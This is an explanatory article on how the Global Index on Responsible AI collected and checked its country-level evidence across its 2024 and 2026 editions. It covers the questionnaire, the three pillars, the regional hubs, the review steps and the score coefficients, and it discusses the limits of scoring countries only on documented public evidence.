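# How the Global Index on Responsible AI gathered its evidence on 138 countries

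## What did the researchers have to find, and what counted as evidence?

The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks countries by what their governments, universities, civil society organisations and companies do to keep artificial intelligence consistent with human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, runs it. The first edition came out in June 2024 and covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. The second came out in July 2026 and covered 135. For both editions, one researcher in each country answered a questionnaire using documented evidence.

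*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the report on the first edition, defines responsible AI as the design, development, deployment and governance of AI in a way that respects all human rights and upholds the principles of AI ethics at every stage of a system's life. Under this definition, everyone involved in a country's AI has duties, which is why the index looks at universities and companies as well as ministries. IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia that works under UNESCO's auspices, traces the benchmarks to two earlier international texts: the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021, and the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

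The researchers had to look for documents and activities and answer fixed questions about them. They did not have to judge whether the AI systems in their country were safe or fair.

### The questionnaire

The first edition split responsible AI into 19 thematic areas, grouped into three dimensions. *Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025), an analysis of the index's data by academics in Bangalore, sorts 18 of the areas as follows.

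| Dimension | Thematic areas |
|---|---|
| Human Rights and AI | Gender equality; data protection and privacy; bias and unfair discrimination; children's rights; labour protection and right to work; cultural and linguistic diversity |
| Responsible AI Governance | Access to remedy and redress; human oversight and determination; impact assessments; national AI policy; proportionality and do no harm; public procurement; responsibility and accountability; safety, accuracy and reliability; transparency and explainability |
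| Responsible AI Capacities | Competition authorities; public sector skills development; international cooperation |

The nineteenth area, which appears in the 2024 report but not in their table, is public participation and awareness.

Each area had 98 questions, so a researcher faced 1,862 in all. Across 138 countries, that makes at most 256,956 answers. The actual number could be much lower if researchers could skip follow-up questions after answering "no" to an opening question, but neither Adams and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues mention whether they could. For instance, only 24 countries had a government framework on public procurement of AI. If the detailed questions about such frameworks appeared only after a "yes", researchers in the other 114 countries never saw them.

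The questions were closed-ended, so researchers chose from set answers. The Center then turned the answers into scores using rules it had fixed beforehand. Kumar and colleagues count 57 indicators, which matches 19 areas with one indicator for each of the index's three categories of evidence.

### Frameworks, actions and non-state actors

In every thematic area, the researcher had to look for government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state actors. The index calls these three categories pillars.

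A government framework is a national or federal law, regulation, policy, strategy or guideline that addresses the implications of AI for the thematic area. In labour protection, for example, Croatia amended its Labour Law in 2022 to deal with algorithmic decision-making at work, adding a chapter on work for digital platforms. The chapter gives employees data protection rights, places obligations on employers and requires that a human stay involved in automated decisions. Only 7 of the 33 labour protection frameworks that Adams and colleagues report were enforceable laws like this one. The other 26 were strategies, policies or guidelines, which also met the definition. A provincial or city law would not have met it, because the framework had to be national or federal.

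One document could also serve as evidence in several thematic areas. A national AI strategy existed in 39% of countries, and in most of those it was the main framework on AI, if not the only one. Much of the work on this pillar was therefore probably rereading the same long document for different subjects. For example, the 2024 report draws on Chile's national AI policy for its objectives on public procurement and on Brazil's AI strategy for its attention to impact assessments.

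Government actions are steps a national government takes to develop or implement a framework, or initiatives it takes where no framework exists. In July 2022 Kazakhstan began piloting social cover for gig workers on platforms that use AI tools, and its labour ministry held discussions with the main platform operators. Adams and colleagues include the case among their "bright spots", short examples of good practice, but don't say which pillar it belongs to. It fits the second half of the definition well because it was a trial accompanied by talks with the platforms, though one could argue that the pilot was a framework because the government formally issued it.

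That definition is broad enough to cover a ministry holding hearings on a future law, an inspectorate enforcing an old law, or an agency running a training scheme under no law. A "yes" on this pillar means that a government did something about the subject, but not necessarily that it carried out a rule it had made.

The third pillar covers universities, civil society organisations and companies that actively work on AI within the thematic area. In Kenya, the Center for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law at Strathmore University produced *The Default Gender in AI Assistant Technologies*, a study of gender bias in African AI products. The center's researchers described biased algorithms and stereotyped portrayals of women. They urged care in adopting foreign systems, which can bring in such biases, and argued for including women in the design of AI. Across all countries and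 areas, the index's researchers identified more than 500 universities and other academic institutions, over 400 civil society organisations and over 350 private companies doing relevant work.

The three pillars can give very different results, as they did for gender equality. Adams and colleagues found government frameworks on gender and AI in 24 of the 138 countries (17%), government initiatives in 37 (27%), and at least one active non-state actor in 67 (49%). A survey of laws and strategies alone would therefore have recorded nothing in 114 countries. The 2024 report does not break down the overlaps, but the totals imply that at least 13 governments had an initiative on gender and AI without a framework, and that at least 30 countries had a university, civil society group or company working on the subject but no government initiative.

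The counts do not represent equal amounts of progress, though. A framework may apply to every employer or public agency in a country, while one university report is enough to put a country among the 67. The Center partly allowed for this when it combined the pillars into an overall score. According to Kumar and colleagues, frameworks and actions each counted for 40% and non-state actors for 20%.

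### What an answer needed behind it

Researchers had to support each response with evidence and enter both in Survey Solutions, an online survey program from the World Bank. Team leaders, outside reviewers and the core research team then reviewed the material. Kumar and colleagues describe a researcher's handbook that, for each thematic area, defined the core concepts, explained why they matter, and gave examples of qualifying evidence and instructions for finding it. Under gender equality, for instance, it defined "frameworks" as governmental guidelines, policies or regulations. The core team also held training workshops that covered the survey program and how reviewers would check the answers.

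This standard is stricter than that of a survey that collects expert opinion. A researcher who believed that the government took children's rights seriously could not answer "yes" without evidence, such as the text of a law. The standard is less clear for a "no", because no document proves that a country lacks a law, and neither Kumar and colleagues nor Adams and colleagues explain what a researcher had to supply in that case. Presumably a record of a search was enough, but that is a guess.

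As for the kinds of source, the examples in the 2024 report give a fair idea of the range:

- statutes, such as Greece's Law 4961/2022 on emerging technologies, under which employers must carry out impact assessments for AI
- official guidance, such as the AI ethics principles that the United Arab Emirates adopted in 2022
- administrative documents, such as Chile's standard bidding formats for algorithm projects, which ask suppliers for bias analyses
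- reports by universities, research institutes and public bodies, among them a summary by Morocco's National Council for Human Rights of its consultations on digital and AI systems
- international commitments, above all adoption of the UNESCO Recommendation, which most countries cited under international cooperation

Neither Adams and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues state a rule on drafts, regional instruments, or the languages of sources and answers. The 2024 report refers readers to the index's website for the full methodology. The Center also outlined its method in a February 2025 brief, *Overview and Introduction: Human Rights and AI*.

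The 2024 report features two draft laws as bright spots. Brazil's Bill No. 2338 of 2023 has a section on impact assessments, and the Philippines' House Bill No. 7913 would give people a right to choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable. The report does not state which pillar the bills counted in or what they added to a score. The press release for the second edition, Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, counts 170 cases in which a framework in one of 39 African countries covered a policy area. It lists "draft policies" among the forms those frameworks took, so at least some drafts counted as frameworks in 2026.

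Regional instruments raise a similar difficulty. The 2024 report credits Palestine with drafting a regional code of ethics, based on the UNESCO Recommendation, as a baseline for Arab countries. A national government drafted the code, but it is not a national framework. European countries pose the same problem on a larger scale, because much of their law on data and AI comes from the European Union. Kumar and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to explain why developed countries score high on data protection. Their interpretation does not show whether a researcher in Portugal, for example, could enter the regulation itself or needed the national law that accompanies it.

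Even less is on record about the languages in which researchers could submit evidence. The Global Center on AI Governance published the first edition's report in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, but we can't infer from this whether a researcher could submit a decree in Kazakh or had to translate it first.

### The dates

Evidence for the first edition had to relate to the two years from 1 November 2021 to 1 November 2023. Adams and colleagues write that the questions were to establish "what conditions were in place" and what actions countries were taking during that time, so a law from 2018 would count if it was still in force. *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results*, a summary by IDFI, the Georgian organisation that served as the hub for Eastern Europe and Central Asia, describes the evidence more narrowly. It says the initiatives in the study "were implemented between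 November 2021 and November 2023". Both descriptions cover a new law or project, but they could lead to different decisions about an old strategy that stayed on a ministry's website throughout the period while nobody acted on it.

Most of the dated examples in the 2024 report fall well within the two years. Croatia's amendment and Kazakhstan's pilot date from 2022. Portugal's changes to its Labour Code date from April 2023, and Singapore's plans for a foundation to develop AI testing tools date from June 2023.

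An Indian example fits the index's criteria less easily. Adams and colleagues report that on 19 May 2021 the Internet Freedom Foundation, a civil society organisation, supported a social activist in petitioning the Telangana High Court over the unregulated use of facial recognition. This was more than five months before the period opened on 1 November 2021. The court then took up the case, and if it did so after the period opened, the example belongs in the first edition. But the report dates only the petition, so we cannot tell whether reviewers applied the opening date strictly or accepted an older case that was still running. The definition of a government action also requires national or federal government, and Telangana is one of India's states. The foundation's support for the petition fits the non-state pillar better than the court's response fits the government one.

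The second edition covered 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, beginning on the day the first period ended. In 2024 the Global Center on AI Governance had planned to publish every year, to start collecting data for the second edition that September and to cover the twelve months up to 1 November 2024. But evidence-gathering began in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), and the period grew to 23 months. The delay made the two editions easier to compare because they now cover periods of nearly equal length, whereas a one-year period would have given governments about half as long to produce anything new.

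### Asking separately about implementation

The first edition recorded frameworks in one pillar and actions in another, and an action did not have to relate to a framework. A country could therefore do well on both with a strategy that nobody implemented and a few unconnected projects. For the second edition, the Center rearranged the pillars into AI policy (laws, regulations and policies, together with their implementation), civil society engagement, and enabling conditions. It also replaced the earlier three dimensions with five: trust and safety, labour and skills, inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, and the use of AI in public services.

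For each policy, the researchers now had to establish first whether a framework existed and then whether anyone was putting it into practice. As evidence of implementation, the Global Center on AI Governance lists institutions, oversight mechanisms, programmes, standards, monitoring systems, budgets, consultations and "other concrete actions". Researchers found such evidence in 55% of cases worldwide where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South.

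Gender equality again illustrates the change. The old questions would have shown only that the number of countries with a framework dealing with gender and AI had more than doubled, from 24 in the first edition to 55 in the second. The new questions also covered implementation, and the researchers found evidence of it in 24 of the 55 countries and none in the other 31. (The two counts of 24 match by coincidence.) For children's rights, 55 countries had frameworks and 27 showed evidence of implementation.

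In the first edition, 37 governments had gender initiatives, including initiatives with no framework behind them. The later figure of 24 countries with implementation includes only countries that had a framework to implement, so the lower number does not show that governments became less active.

The term "implementation" also overstates some of what qualified. A budget line or a consultation counted, as did an oversight body, but a government can hold a consultation without protecting anybody. The new question separates a policy that exists only on paper from one that has led to a documented step, but it does not measure whether that step achieved anything.

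The second edition's researchers also looked for misuse of AI by governments and found credible evidence of it in 35 of the 135 countries. They checked whether governments must disclose the algorithmic systems they use, which only 18% of countries require. Researchers need different sources for these questions than for the frameworks and actions defined in the first edition, because a ministry will usually publish its AI strategy but has little reason to disclose its own unlawful surveillance.

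It is hard to tell how long the new questionnaire was. The Global Center on AI Governance says in its press release that local experts collected more than 68,000 data points, or about 500 per country, but its annual report gives a figure of more than 100,000. Neither document explains the difference, and a data point need not correspond to one question, so these figures cannot be compared directly with the 1,862 questions of 2024.

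## Who gathered the evidence, and who checked it?

For the first edition, regional hubs recruited the in-country researchers, supervised their work and decided whether their answers were good enough to pass on. Reviewers for the index as a whole then checked the answers again.

Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, was leading the project when Canada's foreign ministry and the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian funder, launched it in December 2022, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI*. The Global Center on AI Governance, the project's later home, dates from early 2024, some months after the researchers started work.

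### The network

Published counts of the researchers and organisations involved differ. Adams and colleagues give 138 in-country researchers and list 16 collaborating organisations. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* gives 160 researchers and 15 organisations. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives over 140 country-level researchers and 11 regional hubs, although the founders thank more than 200 researchers in their note in the same document.

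The counts of organisations are easier to reconcile than the counts of people. IDRC writes that lead investigators in South Africa worked with experts from 15 organisations. The longer list has 16 entries, and IDRC may have left out Research ICT Africa because it is the lead organisation. The entry left out could instead be the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, which is an index of AI in Latin America and not an organisation. The number of hubs is lower still, presumably because some collaborators did not run one.

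The figure of 138 people equals one per country. The larger totals may include hub staff, reviewers and advisers, but neither IDRC nor the Center explains who is in them. The 2024 report lists its contributors together without giving their roles, so counting the names doesn't show who the totals include.

The regions are on record for nine of the organisations:

| Organisation | Region |
|---|---|
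| IDFI (Georgia) | Eastern Europe and Central Asia: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyz Republic, Moldova, Mongolia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Ukraine, Uzbekistan |
| Balkan Investigative Reporting Regional Network (BIRN) | Recruited for Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Romania |
| LIRNEasia (Sri Lanka) | 15 countries in Asia |
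| Caribbean Open Institute (Jamaica) | Caribbean |
| Local Development Research Institute (Kenya) | Africa |
| Global Research and Advocacy Group (Senegal) | Africa |
| Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (Ghana) | Africa |
| ILDA (Uruguay) | Latin America |
| Derechos Digitales | Latin America |

It is not clear how the three African hubs divided the continent's 41 countries. LIRNEasia calls itself one of two Asian hubs but doesn't name the other, which could have been Digital Futures Lab in India or the East West Management Institute (EWMI). Birzeit University in Palestine and Concordia University in Canada may have overseen their own regions, but that is a guess based on their locations. None of the 16 collaborators is based in western Europe, so it is unclear who supervised the researchers for that region, which includes the top-ranked country, the Netherlands.

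### From the pilot to the fieldwork

The hubs started work well before there were any researchers to supervise. IDFI, which campaigns for freedom of information, reviewed the research method from March to June 2023 and sent comments to the global team (IDFI, 2023). It then took part in the pilot from July to September. The pilot covered ten countries, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022).

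In the pilot, IDFI itself collected data on Georgia's AI frameworks, government initiatives and the work of non-governmental bodies, partly to test whether the method suited Eastern Europe and Central Asia. IDFI reports that it helped refine the method but doesn't list what changed. It also planned to keep using the pilot data to assess Georgia, so it knew the Georgian evidence first-hand before the main study began. That would have helped it notice gaps in the Georgian researcher's answers, but it also meant that the organisation making the first check on Georgia already had findings of its own.

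IDFI next chose 12 researchers, who all attended training on responsible AI and the research tools from 23 to 26 October 2023. The coverage period closed less than a week later, on 1 November, so they had to reconstruct two years of activity from what they could still find.

Recruitment was tight elsewhere too. BIRN advertised for researchers in nine countries, with a deadline of 25 September 2023 and a start in mid-October. Applicants needed to be aware of recent AI policy, have experience of research and data collection, and be proficient in English and an official language of the country. BIRN then issued a second call for Croatia and Hungary alone, with a deadline of 6 October, which left whoever took the Croatian post a week or two to prepare. The second notice gives no reason, but presumably the first had not produced a suitable candidate for either country.

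The hubs had a lot to do on small budgets. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2023) puts the budget at $54,470 for the 18 months from July 2023 to December 2024, or about $4,500 for each of its 12 countries. It is unclear whether this covered the researchers' fees. IDFI was to recruit and train regional team leaders, recruit researchers and train them jointly with the core team, make sure they understood the survey's main concepts in the same way, oversee data collection, write a regional analysis and publicise the results.

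Some of these duties conflict. IDFI promised to help its researchers collect data whenever they needed it, and the hubs were also responsible for the quality of that data. A supervisor who has helped to find a document is not well placed to decide that it doesn't qualify. But a hub that stayed out of data collection would have been less useful to a researcher answering 1,862 questions alone.

### How the checking worked

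The clearest description of the checks comes from LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). Combined with the other accounts, it gives this sequence:

1. The in-country researcher entered answers and evidence in the survey program.
2. The regional hub examined the completed questionnaire in a separate module for supervisors. It could approve or reject the questionnaire, following a set of written guidelines for regional team leaders.
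3. Once the hub had approved it, reviewers could read the questionnaire and comment. The hub then worked with the researcher to deal with their comments before the final submission.
4. A "global team of quality assessors", as Adams and colleagues call it, reviewed all the data.

The last two steps may overlap, because the reviewers LIRNEasia mentions could be the same people as the quality assessors Adams and colleagues describe. However, Kumar and colleagues distinguish outside reviewers from the core research team, which suggests that the steps were separate.

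Hubs had a fairly well-defined power to stop a questionnaire from going any further. Reviewers could ask for changes, but it is less clear whether they could alter an answer themselves, or who decided if a researcher and a reviewer still disagreed. For example, if a researcher counted a ministry's press release as a government action and the reviewer thought it too weak, the researcher might have had to find better evidence, or the reviewer might have changed the answer to "no". Either would fit LIRNEasia's account.

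It is also hard to judge how strict the process was. Adams and colleagues call the final review "exhaustive" but give no figures for it. Neither they nor the two hubs report how many questionnaires the hubs rejected or how many answers changed after review. There is also no measure of agreement between assessors, which usually comes from having two people assess the same questionnaires separately and counting how often they reach the same result. Having somebody check everything is useful, but two careful assessors could still have applied different standards.

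These accounts also don't mention a stage at which governments could comment on a draft. Officials might have pointed out a guideline that a researcher had missed, but they would also have had an interest in a higher score, which is a reason to leave them out.

While the index was still in preparation, Global Affairs Canada described it as offering policymakers "independently verified data". This is true in that people other than the researcher checked the answers, but the first of those checkers had recruited and trained the researcher, and the later ones worked for the index. According to IDFI's project page, the hubs are responsible for the quality of the evidence, but under the disclaimer in the 2024 report, the project alone is responsible for any error or omission.

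### What changed in the second edition

The Global Center on AI Governance recruited for the second edition through an open call, which drew more than 1,000 applicants for the roles of country-level researcher, country research coordinator and global reviewer. That seems to be far more applicants than BIRN had for Croatia and Hungary in 2023. However, the Center does not break the total down by country, so there may have been very few from some small states.

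The call survives in a repost, *Join the Global Index on Responsible AI as a Country Researcher* (Ogar, 2025). It required more of candidates than BIRN had. They needed in-depth knowledge of AI governance, advanced research skills and the ability to approach officials for evidence. They also had to be free of conflicts of interest, which BIRN had not listed as a minimum requirement. Training was scheduled for September 2025 and the research for October to December. The Center's training emphasized how AI affects gender equality, children's rights and the rights of people with disabilities.

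Pay ranged from $1,000 to $3,000 per researcher, depending on the amount of evidence to collect and the country's cost of living. For the 60 to 80 hours of work in the call, that is $12.50 to $50 an hour. Another advertisement for the same *Country Researcher* post gives these sums per month, which would be up to three times as much over three months. Ogar's version is probably right, since it explains how the Center would set each person's final pay. The other advertisement also calls the job "entry-level", which is odd given the list of qualifications.

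The expected workload seems to have fallen a lot. BIRN had wanted full-time availability from mid-October 2023 to March 2024, or at least four and a half months. Researchers may not have worked all those hours, and other hubs may have asked for less, but even a quarter of that time would be about 170 hours, more than twice the 2025 figure. A shorter questionnaire may explain part of the drop. With about 500 data points per country, the lower of the Center's two counts, a researcher had seven to ten minutes for each. That is very little time to find out whether a ministry ever set up an oversight body it had announced, though it is plenty to record a law already open on the screen.

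Institutes in Europe and North America got a different offer. In *Invitation to Collaborate*, Adeleke, the Center's executive director, asked members of an international network of research centres to take on one or more countries each. The work would take about 20 hours of training and 40 to 60 hours of data collection and review, and Adeleke expected people with master's or doctoral-level training to lead it. It was unpaid because the Center was reserving its funds for "Majority World countries and underrepresented regions".

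That is a defensible way to spend a limited budget, but the unpaid institutes may have had the most to read. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, national frameworks cover an average of 11.1 of the index's topics in the Global North and 4.7 in the Global South. The hours in the two offers would match if the 60 to 80 hours in the open call included training, although its wording suggests otherwise. The number of institutes that accepted is not public. The Center says in its press release that it "hired" 135 local experts, one in each country, which is hard to reconcile with unpaid work by institutes that could each cover several countries.

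The Center also changed the review, but its annual report says only that it revised the data collection strategy to "streamline the review process", without naming any step that it removed or merged. A quicker review could mean less duplication or fewer chances to catch a mistake. Some supervision remained. The Global Center on AI Governance's *we are hiring survey solutions admin*, an advertisement for someone to run the survey program, mentions accounts for both researchers and supervisors in more than 130 countries. The regional hubs also remained. The open call tells researchers to meet the hubs' timelines, and EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* names LIRNEasia, the Local Development Research Institute and ILDA as partners in the index. It is unknown how the hubs shared the checking with the new coordinators and global reviewers.

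The Center's headcounts for the second edition conflict, as its counts of data points do. The press release says there were 135 experts, while the annual report says more than 150 researchers in one place and over 140 in another. The Center does not explain the difference. The higher figures may not come from counting coordinators and reviewers, because although the annual report describes a network that both collected and validated data, it also says that about 150 "country-level researchers" attended the training.

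### Local knowledge and uneven judgement

There are strong reasons to use local researchers. Many of the relevant documents exist only in a national language, and someone who follows a country's politics will know which agency to look at and whether a strategy is still in force. They can also call a ministry. An analyst in Cape Town searching online for evidence on all 138 countries would find the English-language strategies but miss much of the rest, and the countries with the fewest English documents would be at the greatest disadvantage.

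However, a local researcher need not live in the country. Carrington, a Trinidadian journalist, reports that Shurland George, the second edition's researcher for Trinidad and Tobago, comes from there but lives in Toronto. George is also listed among the contributors to the first edition, and that experience is useful. Distance matters little for reading laws online, but it matters more for learning about a small public consultation or a pilot project that never had a website.

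A weakness of this arrangement is that a different person judges each country. One researcher may accept a single sentence on women in a national AI strategy as a framework on gender equality, while another may want a whole chapter. The handbook, the training and the hubs were meant to reduce such differences. Each hub could do this fairly well within its region because the same staff saw every questionnaire. LIRNEasia, for example, could compare its 15 countries with one another. Differences between hubs were harder to catch because only the global reviewers could notice that one region was more lenient than another. All the hubs had the same guidelines, but an investigative journalists' network and a university may well interpret them differently.

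Independence is also hard to ensure because in many countries few people work on AI governance. Hubs that do research on AI policy fit the index's definition of a non-state actor, so their work could count as evidence for the countries they supervised. The Center's staff face a similar problem. Adeleke sat on the committee that Nigeria's communications minister set up to develop a national AI strategy. The strategy came out in August 2024, within the second edition's coverage period, and Nigeria then had the highest score in Africa. There is no sign that Adeleke's role influenced the score, and the Center planned to publish all the evidence, which would let outsiders check. The open call's conflict-of-interest rule applied to country researchers, but the people above them needed one at least as much.

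The Global Data Barometer, an index of how governments manage and publish data, has used a very similar network. Regional hubs supported more than 100 national researchers on its first edition, which covered 109 countries, and over 40 on its second, which covered 43. Its several layers of review protected quality but often slowed the work. In a trial in mid-2025, an AI model read the data protection laws of 34 countries and answered the same questions as the Barometer's experts. The answers matched about 62% of the time. Some mismatches were the model's mistakes, but in several cases the model had found provisions in long legal texts that the expert had partly overlooked and the reviewers had also missed.

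## What can documented public evidence miss?

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the first edition's data depended on what was available and accessible, and that cultural and political biases may have left some thematic areas incompletely covered. They also acknowledge that the questions had to be broad enough to suit 138 very different countries but specific enough to compare them fairly. For instance, a question on public procurement has to make sense both for a government that buys hundreds of AI systems and for one that buys none.

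The evidence was also some months old when each edition was released. The first edition's coverage period ended on 1 November 2023, and Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), the press release announcing the results, is dated 19 June 2024. The second edition's coverage period ended on 30 September 2025, more than nine months before its release on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. Nigeria's AI strategy of August 2024 came after the first edition's coverage period, so for almost two years the index's latest scores did not reflect it.

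Adams and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether the AI systems in a country meet responsible AI standards, what large AI companies do there, or the quality of the frameworks, actions and initiatives that the researchers found. A country could therefore score well on unfair discrimination even if its welfare agency ran a biased system. A company's work on AI ethics could also count in its country's favour, as the work of a non-state actor, without any deduction for harm from the company's products.

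The responsible AI chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers some of this, including AI incidents, tests of AI models and companies' own practices, but it also warns of "persistent gaps in measurement".

On 11 February 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance published a brief, *Lessons in Measuring Responsible AI*. *Unpacking AI's Human Rights Challenges*, which introduces the series, says the brief discusses challenges, lessons and recommendations for better measurement. The Center's later changes suggest some of those challenges. Its annual report says that, after consulting regional experts, it rebuilt the framework to be "more transparent and accessible" and closer to current policy debates. Presumably users had found the old structure hard to follow or act on.

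### The coefficients

The first edition had a partial remedy for not measuring quality. The Center adjusted each country's pillar scores with coefficients built from six series of data:

- from the World Bank: rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption
- from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties: freedom of expression and belief, and associational and organisational rights

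The coefficients for frameworks and actions were meant to reflect how effective government is, and those for non-state actors how freely such groups can operate. Adams and colleagues do not say which series adjusted which pillar, but judging by the series' names, the World Bank data probably adjusted the two government pillars and the Freedom House data the third.

The reasoning is sensible because a law on automated decisions protects people less where courts are weak, and a civil society group can do less where the state restricts it.

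The Center scored each thematic area on each pillar from 0 to 100, averaged the areas to get three pillar scores, adjusted these with the coefficients, and combined them using the pillar weights. Neither Adams and colleagues nor LIRNEasia gives the formula for the coefficients or their range. The example below uses invented scores and coefficients with the 40/40/20 weights, and assumes that each pillar score is multiplied by its coefficient.

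| Pillar | Score from evidence | Coefficient | Adjusted score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 40% | 16.0 |
| Government actions | 40 | 0.8 | 32 | 40% | 12.8 |
| Non-state actors | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 20% | 6.0 |
| Total | | | | | 34.8 |

Without the coefficients, this country would have scored 48. Suppose its labour ministry had also trained inspectors to examine hiring software but published nothing about it. Evidence of that training would have raised the actions score from 40 to 50, and the total to 38. The coefficient can't restore the missing 3.2 points, because it multiplies only what the researcher found. If the researcher had found no actions, the actions pillar would have scored zero with any coefficient.

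The adjustment may make the problem worse. Governments that restrict the press and civil society probably leave less evidence of what they and others do about AI. If these governments also tend to get low ratings, their countries would lose points twice, once because the researcher found little evidence and again because their coefficients were low. This is an inference from the method.

A general rating can also be wrong about AI. It can overrate a country with excellent courts whose AI guideline nobody follows, or underrate a badly governed country that has one competent data protection authority. The World Bank series draw heavily on surveys and expert assessments, and the Freedom House scores are its analysts' judgements. The coefficients therefore brought back some of the expert opinion that the requirement for documents had kept out. LIRNEasia goes too far in claiming that the coefficients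 provide "a precise reflection of the effectiveness of each pillar"; Adams and colleagues claim only a "more precise" one.

IDFI reports an overall score of 17.83 for Georgia, with 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for actions and 16.69 for non-state actors. Weighting these pillar scores 40/40/20 gives exactly the overall score, so they almost certainly include the coefficients already. We therefore can't tell from these figures alone whether the 7.93 for actions comes from a shortage of documented actions, a low coefficient or both.

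The Center's series includes a brief on the relationship between the rule of law and AI governance. Anyone who studies that relationship by comparing the final scores with a measure of the rule of law will find some relationship simply because the Center built one into the scores. The Index researchers' answers, before adjustment, are better data for this comparison.

### No evidence found, or nothing there?

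A researcher may find no framework on children's rights and AI because none exists. But one may exist and be unpublished, or be on a ministry website that was down that week, or take up two paragraphs of a long health strategy that the researcher skimmed.

Adams and colleagues do not say how the index scored an area where the researcher found no evidence. The score was most likely zero, because they describe scoring each thematic area and then averaging. Suppose a country scores 75 for frameworks in each of four areas and has no evidence in the other 15. Its average before adjustment would be about 16 if the empty areas count as zero, and 75 if the Center leaves them out. Two-thirds of countries scored 25 or less overall, which fits counting empty areas as zero much better.

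Other indexes make this easier to check. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* describes the AI and Democratic Values Index, which scores each country on 12 questions, giving 1 point for "yes", 0.5 for "partly" and 0 for "no". That index can miss things too, but readers can see how many points a country loses for a "no".

The 2024 report's wording sometimes hides the difference between missing evidence and missing policy. One chart divides countries into those "with and without" government frameworks on procurement, impact assessments and redress. Another, on gender equality, divides them into those with and without evidence. The second wording is more accurate, since the researchers could establish only whether they had found evidence.

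The difference matters for the report's biggest claim, that nearly 6 billion people live in countries without adequate measures to protect their rights in the context of AI. Adams and colleagues base this on the countries that scored 50 or less, so any undocumented measures in those countries made the number larger. The number also needs checking because the populations in the accompanying chart add up to about 6.3 billion for these countries. The chart also gives 729 million for both of the higher score ranges, which looks like a copying error.

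Missing evidence also mattered because the first edition used government actions as a stand-in for how well frameworks performed. On the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI, 34 countries had a framework, 38 had taken action, and 36% of all countries had done at least one of the two. These figures imply that 11 or 12 countries had a framework but no recorded action. Some of those governments may have done nothing with their framework, while others may have inspected systems or advised agencies without announcing it. The index would have recorded both as having taken no action.

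A low score is also a poor measure of how much danger people are in. Adams and colleagues point out that governments can be expected to have other priorities where few people use AI. If neither had rules for AI, a country that hardly used it would score about the same as one where police and employers used it widely.

### Implementation and misuse in the second edition

The second edition's separate question on implementation made the index more informative but also more dependent on what governments publish. A law usually appears in an official gazette, but evidence that an agency enforces it may exist only in internal files.

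A smaller share of cases had evidence of implementation in the Global South (45%) than worldwide (55%). Governments there may carry out fewer of their policies, but the gap may also partly reflect fewer published budgets and annual reports. The Global Center on AI Governance does not separate the two explanations in its press release, so the second is an inference.

Another possible reason is that much of what the frameworks cover is recent. Since the first edition, the average number of topics that national frameworks cover has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North. Nearly half of the South's current coverage was therefore added since then, compared with about a quarter of the North's. A strategy adopted in mid-2025 had only a few months to produce anything before the end of the period the index covers.

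In Africa, researchers found evidence of implementation for 65.52% of framework cases on labour and skills, but for only 20.45% on ethics and sustainability. Part of the gap could arise because governments like to announce training programmes, while an official who checks a data centre's energy use may never issue a press release. The percentages are also probably based on small numbers of cases, so reporting them to two decimal places gives a false impression of accuracy. The smallest counts that produce them are 19 out of 29 and 9 out of 44. If those are the real counts, one more document on labour and skills would have raised that rate to 69%.

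Misuse is harder still to document. The researchers found credible evidence of it in 35 of the 135 countries. Few governments have to disclose their algorithmic systems, so the researchers presumably had to rely mostly on journalists, courts, civil society groups and leaks. Those sources work best where people can investigate the state without being imprisoned for it.

The figure of 35 is therefore best read as a minimum for the number of governments that misuse AI. The documented cases may also be a poor guide to which governments are worst. In Africa, the Center names Kenya, Ghana and Uganda as having documented cases of "unacceptable-risk AI". Kenya and Ghana also have the third and fourth highest scores on the continent. One explanation is that both have active researchers and journalists who document policies as well as abuses. Two countries are too few to prove this, but a lack of reported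 cases doesn't show that a country uses AI more safely.

The press release does not state whether evidence of misuse lowered a country's score. If such evidence did lower scores, a country with a free press could lose points for misuse that would go unreported in a more secretive country.

### One researcher per country

One researcher answered for each country, so the index cannot measure how much a country's result depends on who that researcher was. IDRC's higher count of researchers may mean that a few countries had more than one, but there is no sign that two people answered the same questionnaire independently.

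Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that rates democracy around the world, handles this differently. For questions that call for judgement, it typically has about five experts rate each country. A statistical model then estimates and corrects for how strict each expert is, and gives an uncertainty range for the result. If four experts rate a country's press as fairly free and one rates it as heavily censored, users can see that the rating is less certain.

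The comparison with V-Dem is somewhat unfair to the Global Index on Responsible AI. V-Dem needs several opinions because documents can't settle many of its questions, and it too uses fewer coders for plain facts. One competent person can establish that Greece passed Law 4961/2022. But many of the index's questions, such as whether a strategy "addresses" gender equality, fall between plain fact and opinion.

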